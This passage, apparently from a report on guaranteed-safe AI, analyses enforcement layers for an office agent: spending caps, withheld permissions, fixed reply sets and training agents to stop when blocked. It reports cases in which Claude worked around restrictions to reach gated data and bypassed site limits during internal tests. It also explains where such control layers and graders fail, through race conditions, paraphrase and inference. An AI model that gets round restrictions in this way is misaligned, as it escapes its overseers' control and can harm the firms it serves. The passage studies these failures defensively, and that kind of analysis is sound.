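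A learned simulator would probably make the dialogue filter more useful, but it wouldn't by itself strengthen the guarantee, because the proof would cover simulated people rather than real ones. The latent shields of He et al. reduced violations without a formal guarantee, and the filter could be valuable in the same way.

### What the disagreement turns on

In their review, Dantas and colleagues found that no approach combined soundness, completeness, scalability, semantic grounding (a correct link between the formulas and what they refer to) and preservation of the agent's usefulness. They also warn that people may relax because a proof exists, even when the formula is a mistranslation.

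Supporters can reply that a system doesn't need all five properties. Completeness matters less if the designer is willing to block many harmless actions, and a small rule makes translation and scale easier. Bajcsy and Fisac's distinction also helps, since a short list of critical needs should be easier to write down than everything people value. The absence of a solution in 38 early studies is also only weak evidence that none exists.

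That reply is convincing for a machine with one job. A chemical plant controller can sacrifice some output for safety, its critical limits are temperatures and pressures, and engineers can refuse to run it outside the conditions they have modelled. The reply is much less convincing for an agent that people buy to do almost any office task. Blocking most harmless actions would defeat that purpose, and even a short list of needs may contain words like "disclose", which are harder to measure than a temperature or pressure. Bajcsy and Fisac themselves note that constraints such as "metal is dangerous in microwaves" are hard to specify exhaustively by hand.

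The disagreement is partly about which systems people will choose to build. Much of the guaranteed safe AI programme looks practical if people are willing to divide work among narrow agents, each with a small model and a checkable rule. Guarantees for a single agent with general access will depend on a model of how other people behave, which does not exist yet.

### Training agents to stop

An agent behind an incomplete layer can treat a blocked action as an obstacle to get around or as a reason to stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended action by the company's model Claude, including cases where it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Agents that behave this way make the first condition harder to meet, because they look for routes that the engineers forgot.

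Training can address this tendency directly. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), Microsoft's draft code would require its own models never to resist correction or shutdown, and to treat any violation of the code as a failure. A model that could finish a task only by breaking a rule should therefore leave the task undone. Microsoft published the draft in September 2026 and planned to use the code in training after six weeks of public comment.

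Training changes what the agent tries to do, whereas an enforcement layer restricts the actions it can take. The trained behaviour may extend to situations that no formula mentions. For example, an agent that has learned to stop might not send the accounts even after the copy has lost its mark. But training gives no guarantee, and it depends on the people or programs that grade the agent's work noticing violations. If they miss a workaround, they will count it as a success and may teach the agent to repeat it.

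How much training adds to the layer's protection depends on whether the two miss the same cases. Suppose an agent tries to break a rule in 10% of tasks and the layer stops 99% of those attempts, so that 0.1% of tasks end in a violation. Training that prevents nine in ten attempts of every kind would reduce this to 0.01%. If it prevents only the obvious attempts, which the layer would have stopped anyway, the figure stays at 0.1%. Both are likely to miss an email that hints at the sale, because the agent and the layer may each fail to recognise it as a disclosure.

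### Guarantees that survive

Some rules remain enforceable however capable the agent is. A spending cap is a good example. The layer holds the payment credentials, keeps a running total S, and permits a payment p only if

S + p ≤ C

where C is the cap. Every payment from the account has to use those credentials, the amount is an exact label, and declining to pay is always possible. The rule needs no model of what shopkeepers or the agent will do next.

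Engineers can still implement a spending cap incorrectly. Suppose the cap is $500, the total stands at $450, and two copies of the agent each request $40 at the same moment. If the layer checks both requests before it updates the total, both pass and the firm spends $530. To prevent this, the layer has to reserve the money as part of the check. It also has to handle subscriptions carefully, because one approval can lead to many payments. Even a perfect cap limits only the money that leaves this account, so the agent could still agree by email to buy something that exceeds it.

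Withholding a permission can give an even stronger guarantee. If the office agent has no access to the bakery's file or to anything derived from it, its emails will be the same whatever the file contains. This enforces the ban on leaks, which a monitor cannot do by watching a single run, and nobody has to define what counts as disclosure. The firm does have to find the other sources of the information, including old emails that quote the file and colleagues who might answer the agent's questions about it.

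*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after these findings. If the block covers every route to the internet, a model under evaluation cannot submit a form on a real website, whatever actions it attempts, but the evaluations can no longer show how the model behaves on the live web.

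| Rule for the office agent | What a layer can guarantee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spend no more than $500 | payments from the account stay within the cap | the agent promises money by email |
| Never open the bakery's file | nothing the agent writes depends on the file | the same facts are stored elsewhere |
| Attach no marked file to an outside email | those exact files do not leave by email | the agent paraphrases or copies them |
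| Never disclose the bakery's data | nothing beyond the narrower rules above | a reader infers the secret |

Caps work best for harms that build up gradually. Losing $20 is less serious than losing $500, so a limit on total losses helps. A limit of 20 outside emails a day protects much less against disclosure, because the first email can contain the whole secret.

When the agent needs both the file and contact with outsiders, the firm can still restrict what the agent sends. Suppose the agent may read the accounts but must answer outside questions with one of eight prewritten replies, such as "we have filed the return" or "please call the office". Each reply then carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, provided the layer also fixes when the agent replies and to whom. This bound holds for any policy, but it limits only the amount of information, so a single reply could still reveal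 whether the bakery is for sale, which takes one bit.
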